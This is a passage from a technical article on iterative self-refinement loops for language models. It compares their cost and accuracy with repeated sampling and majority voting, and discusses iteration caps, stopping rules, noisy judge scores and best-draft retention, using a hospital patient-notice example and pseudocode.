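The last term comes from rereading. Each revision uses every draft so far and its comments, so over $R$ rounds the refiner reads $1 + 2 + \dots + R$ pairs of draft and comments, a sum that grows with the square of the number of rounds. Going from four rounds to eight nearly triples the reading, from 21,500 tokens to 63,300. If the refiner read only the latest draft and comments, the same change would slightly less than double its reading, to 26,900 tokens.

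Reading a token usually costs less than writing one. If it costs a fifth as much, the full-history loop costs the same as writing 10,500 tokens. Seven drafts and a judging call would cost the same as writing 9,500, so a fair comparison sets seven drafts against four rounds. The drafts are also faster, because a program can request them all at once, while the loop's nine calls must run one after another. A small evaluator would make the comments cheaper, and Yang and colleagues found that even a tiny one improved revisions.

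### Two early comparisons

Madaan and colleagues tested whether Self-Refine did well only because it produced more text. ChatGPT wrote four samples without feedback, and people preferred the refined output to all four. This test is demanding in one respect, because the refined output has to beat even the best sample. No selector chose one of the samples for the comparison, so poor selection can't explain the result.

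The budgets were not equal, though. With the token sizes above, four drafts take 2,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens, far less than four rounds of Self-Refine. The worked examples in the feedback and refinement prompts also gave the loop more guidance. A fairer test would put those examples in the sampling prompt too and allow about seven drafts.

The same paper compares the loop with choosing the best of a larger number of samples on code optimisation. GPT-4 with Self-Refine made 36.0% of programs faster using at most four samples. An existing system reached 35.2% with the best of 16 samples and 38.3% with the best of 32. The systems didn't all use the same model, so these figures can't show which method is better, but they show that sampling can match the loop's results when it is easy to tell which output is best.

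*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, an older study from OpenAI, came closer to giving each method the same amount of computation. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to summarise one aspect of a text, criticise the summary and revise it. The models also learned to estimate whether an answer had flaws and whether a critique was helpful, so they could select their own best attempts.

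For the largest models, revising improved on the original summary, with or without a critique. Critiques seemed to help further only when the model wrote several and used the one it rated most helpful. This took roughly as much computation as writing eight new summaries and picking the best, and did about as well. Picking the best of eight revisions written without a critique seemed to do better still. Based on these noisy results, Saunders and colleagues warned that critiques "may not be competitive if controlling for compute". They were mildly surprised that revising did about as well as writing new summaries, since a new summary can avoid the problems of a bad original, while a revision has to start from it.

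### Refinement against repeated sampling

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) makes a much stricter comparison on mathematics. It counts every token a method writes, including critiques, and compares the method with a majority vote over as many independent answers as fit in the same number of tokens. It tests three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 150 questions from each of two benchmarks, GSM8K (school problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems). Self-Refine ran for three rounds.

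| Model and benchmark | One answer (%) | Self-Refine (%) | Tokens written by Self-Refine | Majority vote at that cost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 1,784 | 78.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 3,467 | 53.6 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 1,436 | 88.1 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 2,705 | 63.7 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 1,374 | 92.3 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 2,627 | 73.0 |

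Self-Refine trailed the vote by 3.6 to 6.3 points. It used about five or six times as many tokens as a single answer, but its accuracy was exactly the same in five of the six rows. Most of the gap therefore came from the vote improving accuracy with the same number of tokens.

Three of the six deficits were statistically significant after a correction for testing several methods. The results on the competition problems are harder to interpret because a limit on answer length cut off some long solutions, and a vote can still be correct when a few answers are unfinished. On the questions every method finished, the 7B model's deficit shrank from 6.3 points to 4.5 and was no longer significant.

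Counting only the tokens written favours Self-Refine, because it omits the computation needed to reread drafts and comments. On the other hand, a math problem gives a critique little to work with, because the answer is either right or wrong. Mirzaei also points out that a majority vote is impossible for prose, where no two drafts are likely to be identical. Majority voting is the loop's strongest rival on mathematics, but a program working on essays has to choose between drafts in some other way.

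Taking the most common of several answers may work better than having a model judge which is best. Mirzaei had each model pick the best of eight answers, then compared its pick with the most common answer among the eight. The most common answer beat the model's pick by 5.3 to 17.3 points for the two smaller models. At 7B the gap was only 1.3 to 2.0 points and not significant, mostly because the model's pick usually matched the most common answer at that size. When the two differed and exactly one was right, the 7B model's pick was right in only 20% of cases on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500.

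*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that parallel attempts beat successive ones, on 30 competition problems. For these models, revising without critique, prompted by "Please re-answer", was more accurate and used less computation than finding problems in the solution and improving it.

*The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports the opposite result. It has a model review and continue its own reasoning over several steps, then combines the answers in a vote weighted by the model's certainty in each. This beat parallel sampling at matched compute. The models had at least 20 billion parameters, compared with at most 7 billion in Mirzaei's test, so they may have been better at reviewing their work. The weighted vote may also explain part of the lead. Compute was matched by capping tokens at 4,096 per step, or 12,288 for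 three parallel attempts, so the methods could still have generated different amounts of text.

A loop can also save computation by doing less on easy questions. *CoRefine* (2026) uses the model's confidence to decide how much refinement an answer needs. Its loop averaged 1.4 to 4.8 iterations and needed a quarter to a half as much computation as majority voting, which used its full number of samples on every question.

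### One agent or several?

Systems with several agents often use far more tokens than the single agent they are compared with. Zhou and Cheng, for example, compared their search for specialised stages with Self-Refine without matching the two methods' budgets.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single-agent and multi-agent systems the same limit on thinking tokens, which include intermediate reasoning but not prompts or final answers. The questions require a model to connect several facts, and a model judge compared each answer with the correct one. The table shows the average percentage correct over four models and two benchmarks.

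| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential agents | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

In the sequential design, each agent solves one step of a plan. In the debate, two agents answer, criticise each other's answers and pass everything to a third agent. The debate is the closest of these designs to a critique-and-revise loop. In the ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

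The single agent had the highest average at every token limit from 500 up, and it used fewer thinking tokens than the multi-agent designs. But its lead over debate was only 0.6 points at 10,000 tokens, and on the harder benchmark debate often scored highest with Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is stronger evidence that extra agents rarely help than that they do harm.

Tran and Kiela explain the result with information theory. Let $C$ be everything in the single agent's context, $M$ the messages that agents write from it, and $Y$ the right answer. Then

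$$I(Y; C) \ge I(Y; M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can lose information from the context but can't add any. The argument assumes a model that uses its whole context perfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, the sequential agents did better than the single agent, perhaps because working in steps helped to filter out the noise.

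The argument applies most directly to pipelines that pass along summaries. In a critique-and-revise loop, the refiner usually receives the original task and the complete draft, so it lacks only the reasoning that the generator didn't write down.

In the same experiments, a stronger model did better on one benchmark with a single call than a weaker model did in any of the arrangements. Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a single agent limited to 500 thinking tokens, got 60.0% right, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash reached at most 56.4% with a limit of 10,000. Madaan and colleagues found a larger gap. When ChatGPT criticised and revised math solutions by the much weaker Vicuna-13B, accuracy rose from 24.2% to 40.5%, but ChatGPT solved 74.8% when it answered the questions itself. If a developer can afford a strong refiner, it often makes sense to have it write the first draft too.

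### What happens on open-ended tasks?

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested sampling and revision on long answers to medical and scientific questions. Two models served in turn as the judge, and a third, larger model graded the results.

Choosing among four drafts raised the score by an average of 7.8 points over a single answer, and choosing among 40 raised it by 17.2. The drafts' average quality stayed about the same, so the gain came from selection. One round of revision helped in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. It required two answers from the writer and two calls to the judge, far less than writing 40 drafts. Zhang and colleagues didn't match the budgets, so we can't tell which method raises the score more per token.

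For both methods, the judge also received the marking criteria that the grader used for each question. Many real writing tasks don't come with such criteria, so the results probably overstate what either method could do with a general rubric. Selection worked less well on unfinished text. When a judge picked the most promising of four continuations at each step, one model's science score fell from 55.1 to 40.5 or 45.7, depending on the judge.

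In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained separate feedback and edit models on comments and revisions written by people. Their system could use extra computation to produce more drafts, comments or edits. Producing more of any of the three raised the score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and the best combination reached 92.7.

Extra comments probably take less computation to write than extra drafts or edits. In the training data, human comments averaged 438 characters, while the responses selected for editing averaged 1,643. The higher scores suggest that revision can be a good use of computation on open-ended tasks when the critic and editor are trained for their roles. They don't show that this is true of Self-Refine, which uses one model for every step without training it for any of them.

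### When sampling should win

Best-of-n sampling needs drafts that differ in quality and a judge that can tell which is better. Suppose the quality of the drafts follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the judge's scores, also normal, have a correlation of $r$ with quality among drafts for the same task. The expected gain over a random draft is

$$r\,\sigma\,m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the expected value of the largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.16 for five drafts and 1.77 for 16. On a 100-point scale with $\sigma = 5$, five drafts and a judge with $r = 0.7$ gain about 4 points. If the drafts are nearly alike, with $\sigma = 1$, the gain is only 0.8. More than tripling the number of drafts to 16 raises the gain by about half, so a better judge is often worth more than extra drafts.

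Judges can be much worse at choosing between drafts than their overall record suggests. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 user prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from recognising which prompts had better responses in general, which doesn't help a program choose between drafts. Selecting responses by these scores achieved 21% of the improvement that a perfect judge would have achieved.

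Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and it gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs. When Landesberg asked it to compare two responses directly, it captured 61% of the possible improvement, compared with 21% when it scored the same responses separately. Some of those pairs included a deliberately bad response, which made the choice easier, and the advantage was less consistent with four responses. A developer who compares a loop with best-of-n should still try direct comparisons first, since a crude scoring method would make best-of-n look worse than it is.

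### When revision should win

Revision has the advantage when a text must satisfy many requirements at once. One draft of the patient notice might include the advice on diabetes but use difficult words, while another is plain but leaves the advice out. A refiner can add the missing sentence to the plainer draft, whereas a judge can only choose between the two.

A calculation shows how much the number of requirements matters. Suppose a first draft meets each requirement with probability 0.8, independently of the others. In each round, revision fixes half of the unmet requirements and breaks 5% of the met ones. After four rounds, each requirement is met with probability of about 0.90. The table compares this loop with generating seven drafts and using a judge that always recognises a draft that meets every requirement.

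| Number of requirements | Chance that one of seven drafts meets all | Chance that the text meets all after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 88% | 55% |
| 20 | 8% | 13% |

With six requirements, sampling does much better than the loop, because at least one draft is likely to meet all six by chance. With 20, hardly any draft meets them all, and the loop does better even though it sometimes breaks parts that were already right. The result depends on how often revision fixes faults and how often it introduces them. If revision never broke anything, the loop would succeed 93% of the time with six requirements and 78% with 20.

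Real drafts by the same model also share mistakes. If the model wrongly treats black coffee as allowed before a glucose test, all seven notices may recommend it. A judge with the hospital's leaflet can reject all seven but has no correct draft to choose. A refiner with the same leaflet can correct the sentence, so external feedback helps a loop more than it helps a selector.

A program can also combine new drafts with repeated revision, a mixture that Saunders and colleagues guessed would be best with enough computation. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025) describes one such design, in which a model writes several drafts in parallel, condenses them into a short summary and uses that summary to write the next set. The last round produces a single answer. Because the summary has a fixed maximum length, the total amount of text the model reads doesn't grow with the square of the number of rounds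 as it does in Self-Refine.

Merging drafts may not combine the best parts of each. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites evidence that models asked to synthesise several answers often just copy one of them. When that happens, a judge could have made the selection by naming the draft it preferred, without the computation needed for a full rewrite.

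## When should the loop stop?

A loop needs an iteration cap and usually benefits from a stopping rule as well. The cap limits the cost of each text and the risk that repeated revision will damage it. A developer sets the cap in advance, based on the budget and on results with similar texts. The stopping rule ends the loop early for a particular text if another round seems pointless. Without this rule, an excellent first draft goes through as many revisions as a poor one. The cap is still necessary because a text that never satisfies the rule would otherwise stay in the loop indefinitely.

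### How many rounds should the cap allow?

Published limits on the number of rounds are low. *Self-Refine* generally allowed up to four, and *RefineBench* (Lee and colleagues) allowed five turns, which also comes to four revisions. *MAGA-Bench* (Song, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) allowed one round of Self-Refine when building a collection of machine-written texts to test AI-text detectors. A batch of 72,000 texts took 28 hours without refinement and 108 hours with one round.

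The number of rounds worth allowing depends heavily on the feedback. The table shows the percentage of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in that benchmark that met every item on their checklists after each revision.

| What the model received | First answer | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its previous answer only | 29.5 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| The whole checklist | 29.5 | 70.7 | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.8 |
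| The items it had failed | 29.5 | 76.4 | 87.9 | 92.3 | 94.7 |

Without help, the first revision gained 1.2 of the 1.8 points, so stopping there would have lost only 0.6. With the whole checklist, the first revision gained far more, but later ones still added only one or two points each. When the feedback identified the failed items, the second revision added 11.5 points and the third added 4.4. A cap of one or two revisions therefore seems reasonable for self-feedback, and three or four for a loop that gets new information in each round.

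These are averages for one model on one benchmark, so a developer should measure the gains on the actual task. The developer can run a sample of texts for more rounds than the budget normally allows, save every draft, and have a judge outside the loop compare each version with the one before it. The loop can then be capped at the round where the judge stops preferring the later version.

The number of rounds is also an imprecise measure of cost, because later rounds use more tokens when the refiner rereads the full history. It makes sense to cap tokens or spending as well.

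### Letting the evaluator end the loop

The simplest rule is to stop when the evaluator finds nothing left to fix. In the unaided setting, Lee and colleagues told each model to keep revising until there was "absolutely nothing left to refine", and then to reply with a termination marker. Most models stopped, on average, around the third or fourth turn, although none got more than about 31% of its answers completely right.

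The answers score higher when each checklist item is counted separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 72.5% of the items in its first answers and 71.4% by the fifth turn, so it lost slightly more items than it gained.

Proprietary reasoning models stopped earlier than open ones, and models that continued longer tended to score lower. Stronger models may have had fewer changes to make, so this doesn't mean that the weaker models would have improved by stopping sooner.

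*MAS-Orchestra* (Ke, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that reflects on its answer and revises it if it finds an error. The agent averaged 3.7 calls per question on 30 competition mathematics problems (112 calls in total) and 2.6 on 198 graduate-level science questions (518 calls). If accepting a first answer takes two calls and each revision adds two more, this works out to about 0.9 revisions per mathematics problem and 0.3 per science question.

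The rule kept the loop's computation low, and accuracy on the mathematics problems was 60.8%, compared with 50.0% for a single pass. On the science questions, accuracy was only 62.4%, compared with 60.5%. About 38% of the final science answers were wrong, but the agent had revised its answers to at most about 31% of the questions, so it must have accepted some wrong answers at the first check.

An evaluator can also keep requesting changes when the text is already good enough, which is a risk with the prompt in Anthropic's sample code. Separating required corrections from optional suggestions, and continuing the loop only for required corrections, helps prevent this. For the patient notice, adding a missing item would be a required correction, while making the opening slightly smoother would be an optional suggestion.

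### Stopping when an external check passes

A word counter or a set of software tests is more reliable than the evaluator's opinion, but only about what it measures. A notice of 110 words passes the length check even if it recommends black coffee. A revision can also pass one check while making the text worse in another way. Deleting the advice on diabetes might be the quickest way to get the notice under 120 words, and the word counter wouldn't detect the omission.

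The program should therefore run every required check on every new draft, including those the previous draft passed. Some combinations of requirements may also be impossible. If the hospital wanted all six items in 30 words, more rounds wouldn't help, and the loop should stop at the cap and send the text to a member of staff.

### Score thresholds and rounds without improvement

Many loops stop once a draft reaches a set score, such as 8 out of 10, but the meaning of that score depends on how strict the evaluator is. To choose a meaningful threshold, a developer can have people sort a sample of drafts into acceptable and unacceptable, then pick a score that few unacceptable drafts reach. Each important criterion also needs its own minimum, as in *AMEND*.

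A score threshold is hard to set if nobody knows how good a given text can become. The loop can instead stop after a set number of rounds without a new best score, often called the patience.

Stopping the loop after one failed revision (a patience of one) is risky because the next revision may help. In *Write, Execute, Refine*, the success rate on file-system tasks fell after the first revision of the instructions, then rose well above its starting point after the second.

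Suppose each revision has a 40% chance of producing a better draft. A loop that stops after one failed revision (a patience of one) has a 60% chance of stopping without any improvement. A patience of two lowers that chance to 36%, and a patience of three lowers it to 22%. However, a loop that runs out of patience always discards the drafts from its last two or three rounds.

Random variation in the scores can also keep the loop going. If all the drafts are equally good, the second has a one-in-two chance of scoring higher than the first, and the third has a one-in-three chance of scoring higher than both. With a patience of two, a loop that improves nothing would continue past its second round two times out of three.

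### Stopping when the text hardly changes

A program can also measure how much each revision changes the text. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from a 2025 machine-learning conference ten times each. There was no separate evaluator. Every call used the same prompt, which asked the model to make the abstract clearer and more concise, keep the technical content the same, and leave sentences alone if they were already optimal.

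To measure each change, Wu and colleagues counted the characters that would have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one version into the next, then divided by the length of the longer version. If $\Delta_t$ is the change from version $t$ to version $t+1$, the average followed

$$\Delta_t \approx A e^{-kt} + c$$

with $A = 0.0585$, $k = 0.923$ and $c = 0.0070$. The fit was very close ($R^2 = 0.990$). By this curve, the first revision changes about 6.6% of the text, the second 3.0%, the third 1.6% and the fourth 1.1%. The changes then approach a floor of 0.7%, which is about eight characters in an abstract of 1,200.

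A loop that waits for two identical versions may spend several rounds on hyphens and commas. The paper's rule instead requires two consecutive revisions that each make an edit of less than 2% and change the word count by less than 3%. All 50 abstracts met this rule within ten revisions. The first of the two small edits came after an average of 2.4 revisions, so a loop using the rule would have stopped after roughly three or four.

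These figures are for the model's default temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. At a temperature of zero, where the model nearly always picks the likeliest word, the abstracts settled about one revision sooner. They all eventually reached a point where a revision changed nothing, after 2.6 revisions on average. Fifteen abstracts from 2020 behaved similarly, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on the original authors having used a language model.

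To test whether the stable versions were better, Wu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the original, first and tenth versions of ten abstracts from the zero-temperature runs. It chose the tenth version every time. The table shows its average scores out of five.

| Version | Clarity | Conciseness | Scientific style | Technical fidelity | Unnecessary change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
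| First revision | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Tenth revision | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

The models that revised and judged the abstracts come from different developers, so this is better evidence than a loop's own scores. But the sample is very small, and ten choices out of ten are compatible with a true preference rate as low as about 70%. No human experts checked whether the revised abstracts kept their technical meaning.

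Gemini also never scored the version where the rule would have stopped the loop. That version was probably similar to the tenth, because most of these abstracts had nearly stopped changing by the third revision. The scores therefore support making a second or third revision, but they can't show that the seven or so after that helped.

Text that has stopped changing may still be bad. The reviser leaves the text alone once it finds nothing else to fix, so stopping at that point has the same weakness as asking the evaluator whether the text is finished. If the model wrongly treats black coffee as allowed for patients, the notice can stop changing with that error still in it.

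Small edits can also be important. If the 82-word patient notice gave the fasting time as 6 hours instead of 8, correcting it would change one character in about 420, or 0.2% of the text. Under the rule, this would count as almost no change.

Some loops never settle. If one round adds an example and the next removes it to save space, every edit is large but the text makes no progress. Comparing each new draft with every earlier one would catch this. The risk is probably higher when an evaluator supplies new comments every round than with these abstracts, where the prompt discouraged needless edits.

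### Weighing another round against its cost

*Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) treats the choice between stopping and revising again as an optimal stopping problem, like deciding whether to accept an offer for a house or wait for another. Unlike the rules above, this approach accounts for whether the next improvement is worth the resources it would take.

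Let $x$ be the best score so far, from 0 to 1, and let $g(x) = \beta x$ be what a text with that score is worth, where $\beta$ is the value of a perfect one. Another round costs $C$ and changes the best score to $f(x, w)$, where $w$ stands for the randomness in the model's output. If the loop has completed $n$ rounds, the value of the best decision satisfies the Bellman equation

$$V_n(x) = \max\left\{\, g(x),\; -C + E\left[V_{n+1}(f(x, w))\right] \right\}$$

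The first term is the value of stopping now. The second is the expected value of paying for another round and making the best decision afterwards. The loop must stop at the cap, so $V_N(x) = g(x)$, and a program can compute the values for earlier rounds by working backwards from there.

In general the best score at which to stop could differ from round to round. Hammar and colleagues prove that a single threshold works for every round before the cap if two conditions hold:

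- A better current draft never leads to a worse expected result after the next round.
- The expected improvement never grows as the score rises.

The loop also has to keep its best draft, so that the score can't fall. If another round isn't worth its cost now, the second condition then means that it won't become worthwhile later. The program needs to look only one round ahead, and the threshold $\alpha$ is the score at which

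$$\beta\,E[f(\alpha, w) - \alpha] = C$$

The second condition can fail. In *Write, Execute, Refine*, the second revision of the agent instructions helped more than the first. In such cases, a rule based only on the next round may stop the loop just before the largest gain.

Hammar and colleagues tested the method on programming tasks, where the score combines running time with memory use and is zero if the program fails its tests. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.1 Codex Mini for ten rounds on 50 tasks. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, but each round added $0.0025 to $0.01 to the cost, depending on the model. They used these results to estimate how the score changes from one round to the next, then calculated the thresholds from that estimate.

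On 50 other tasks, they compared the thresholds with fixed caps of one to six rounds and with an existing adaptive method, using four values of $\beta$. The calculated threshold gave the highest net value in all 12 combinations of model and $\beta$. The best fixed cap changed with $\beta$ and was higher when quality was worth more, so no single cap could suit every use, even for the same model and tasks.

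The result probably carries over only partly to prose. Running a program gives a fairly accurate score, and the test tasks came from the same benchmark as the tasks used to set the thresholds. The method also does not account for how a text reached its score. A draft that has been stuck at 0.6 for five rounds gets the same prediction as one that has just reached 0.6, although the first is presumably harder to improve. It would be sensible to add a patience limit, which stops the loop after a set number of rounds without improvement.

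### A worked example

Suppose each round closes 30% of the gap between a text's current quality and perfect quality, and a perfect text is worth $0.50. A round that starts from quality $x$ is then worth $0.50 \times 0.30 \times (1 - x)$ dollars. For a text that starts at 0.5, the rounds look like this:

| Round | Quality afterwards | Value of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.650 | 7.5 cents |
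| 2 | 0.755 | 5.3 cents |
| 3 | 0.829 | 3.7 cents |
| 4 | 0.880 | 2.6 cents |
| 5 | 0.916 | 1.8 cents |
| 6 | 0.941 | 1.3 cents |
| 7 | 0.959 | 0.9 cents |

If a round costs one cent, the loop should stop after six rounds, because the seventh would add less than a cent of improvement. If a round costs five cents, the loop should stop after two. Six rounds at that price would cost 30 cents and produce improvements worth only 22 cents.

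The same calculation gives a threshold of 0.933 when a round costs one cent and 0.667 when it costs five. A text that starts at 0.8 would get four rounds at one cent each and none at five. A cap alone sets the same limit for every text.

The example assumes that every round costs the same. In Self-Refine, the refiner's context grows, so later rounds cost more and the loop should stop at a lower score the longer it runs. The stopping point also depends on the value of the text. A hospital that prints a notice for thousands of patients would value an improvement at much more than a few cents, so the loop would be limited by how much revision can improve the notice rather than by cost.

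### What happens when the scores are noisy?

A model's score for an essay is much less reliable than a measurement of running time. Random errors in the score disrupt the calculation in two ways, even if the evaluator doesn't tend to inflate its scores over the rounds.

A lucky score can end the loop too soon. Suppose the loop stops when a draft scores above 0.85, every draft has a true quality of 0.70, and the evaluator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10. A single draft has a 7% chance of scoring above 0.85, but the chance that at least one of seven drafts does is 38%. The loop would then stop and report a high score for a text that had not improved.

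The second problem is that noise can make useless rounds look worthwhile, because a program that keeps the higher of two scores counts a lucky score as progress. If the retained draft's recorded score matches its true score of 0.70 and the next draft is equally good, the recorded score will still rise by 0.04 on average. In the worked example, that false gain would appear to be worth two cents, twice the cost of a cheap round. A developer who estimates gains from these scores will set the threshold too high.

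Averaging several scores for each draft helps if their errors are independent. Using four scores halves the standard deviation of the average compared with a single score, but takes four evaluations per draft. Averaging does not correct a mistake that the evaluator makes every time.

The loop can also require a minimum improvement before replacing a draft. With errors of the same size, a revision that is only as good as the old draft will score higher half the time. If it has to score at least 0.10 higher, the chance falls to 24%, and with a margin of 0.20, to 8%. But a margin of 0.10 would also reject half of the revisions that really are 0.10 better. These figures assume that the evaluator scores the old draft again for each comparison. If the program instead keeps using an old score that was too high by chance, it may reject good revisions for the rest of the loop.

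### Keeping the best draft

A stopping rule determines when the loop ends, and best-so-far retention makes the program return the best draft instead of the last one. The candidates should include the first draft, because sometimes every revision makes the text worse.

Answers can get worse when the loop doesn't keep the best version, as DeepSeek-R1's did in RefineBench's unaided runs. Its first answers met 44.8% of the checklist items and its second 44.3%. Between the second and third turns, 8.1% of all items went from unmet to met, but 19.1% went from met to unmet. The share met fell to 33.7% and ended at 34.5%. If the program had kept the version of each answer that met the most items, the final share would have been at least 44.8%.

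A real loop wouldn't have the benchmark's checklist, so the benefit of retention would depend on how well the loop's own evaluator detects the loss. In the earlier two-rate model, a loop that repairs 20% of faulty texts and spoils 5% of good ones each round levels off at 80% good texts. If an evaluator picks the better version 80% of the time when one is good and the other faulty, the loop would accept repairs to only 16% of the faulty texts each round, but it would spoil only 1% of the good ones, and the limit would rise to 94%.

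If the evaluator chose at random, it would reject half of the repairs and half of the damage. The limit would still be 80%, but the loop would take longer to reach it. The value of retention therefore depends on how accurately the evaluator compares drafts. Comparing the two drafts directly, in both orders, may work better than scoring them separately.

The developer also has to decide how to judge which draft is best. Over the five turns, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced slightly more answers that met every item, but the share of individual items it met fell slightly. A program that looks for complete answers could keep a different draft from one that counts items. For the patient notice, the staged pipeline's priority rule, which puts facts first, could decide which draft to keep.

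### A loop with a cap, a stopping rule and retention

The following pseudocode combines these controls. In it, `evaluate` returns comments and the results of all required checks, and `better` compares two drafts.

```
best = generate(task)
report = evaluate(task, best)
rejected = none
misses = 0

repeat at most CAP times:
    if report passes every required check:
        stop repeating

    new = refine(task, best, report, rejected)
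    new_report = evaluate(task, new)

    if better(new, new_report, best, report):
        best = new
        report = new_report
        rejected = none
        misses = 0
    else:
        rejected = new and new_report
        misses = misses + 1
        if misses == PATIENCE:
            stop repeating

return best, report
```

Each revision starts from the best draft so far, so the loop doesn't build on a damaged one. The refiner also receives the most recent rejected draft and its report. Without them, the refiner's context would be the same as before, and at a temperature of zero it would probably write the same bad revision again.

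Four rounds take ten calls here, compared with nine in Self-Refine, because the program must evaluate the final draft before deciding whether to keep it. If `better` also uses a model, its calls are extra. A developer with reliable data on the value of each round could replace the patience test with the cost calculation.

For the patient notice, the cap might be three and the patience two. The `better` function could reject any draft that introduces a factual error or loses one of the six required items, and otherwise prefer the draft with fewer faults. Suppose the first revision removes the coffee and adds the advice on diabetes, but drops the sentence about medicines. The program rejects it and revises the first draft again, with the missing sentence listed in the refiner's context. If the second revision makes all the corrections and keeps the advice on medicines, it passes and the loop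 ends. If it fails too, the program returns the first draft, which still mentions coffee.

The program returns the report along with the text because stopping at the cap, or after too many rounds without improvement, does not show that the notice is safe to print. The hospital should send any notice with a failed check to a member of staff.
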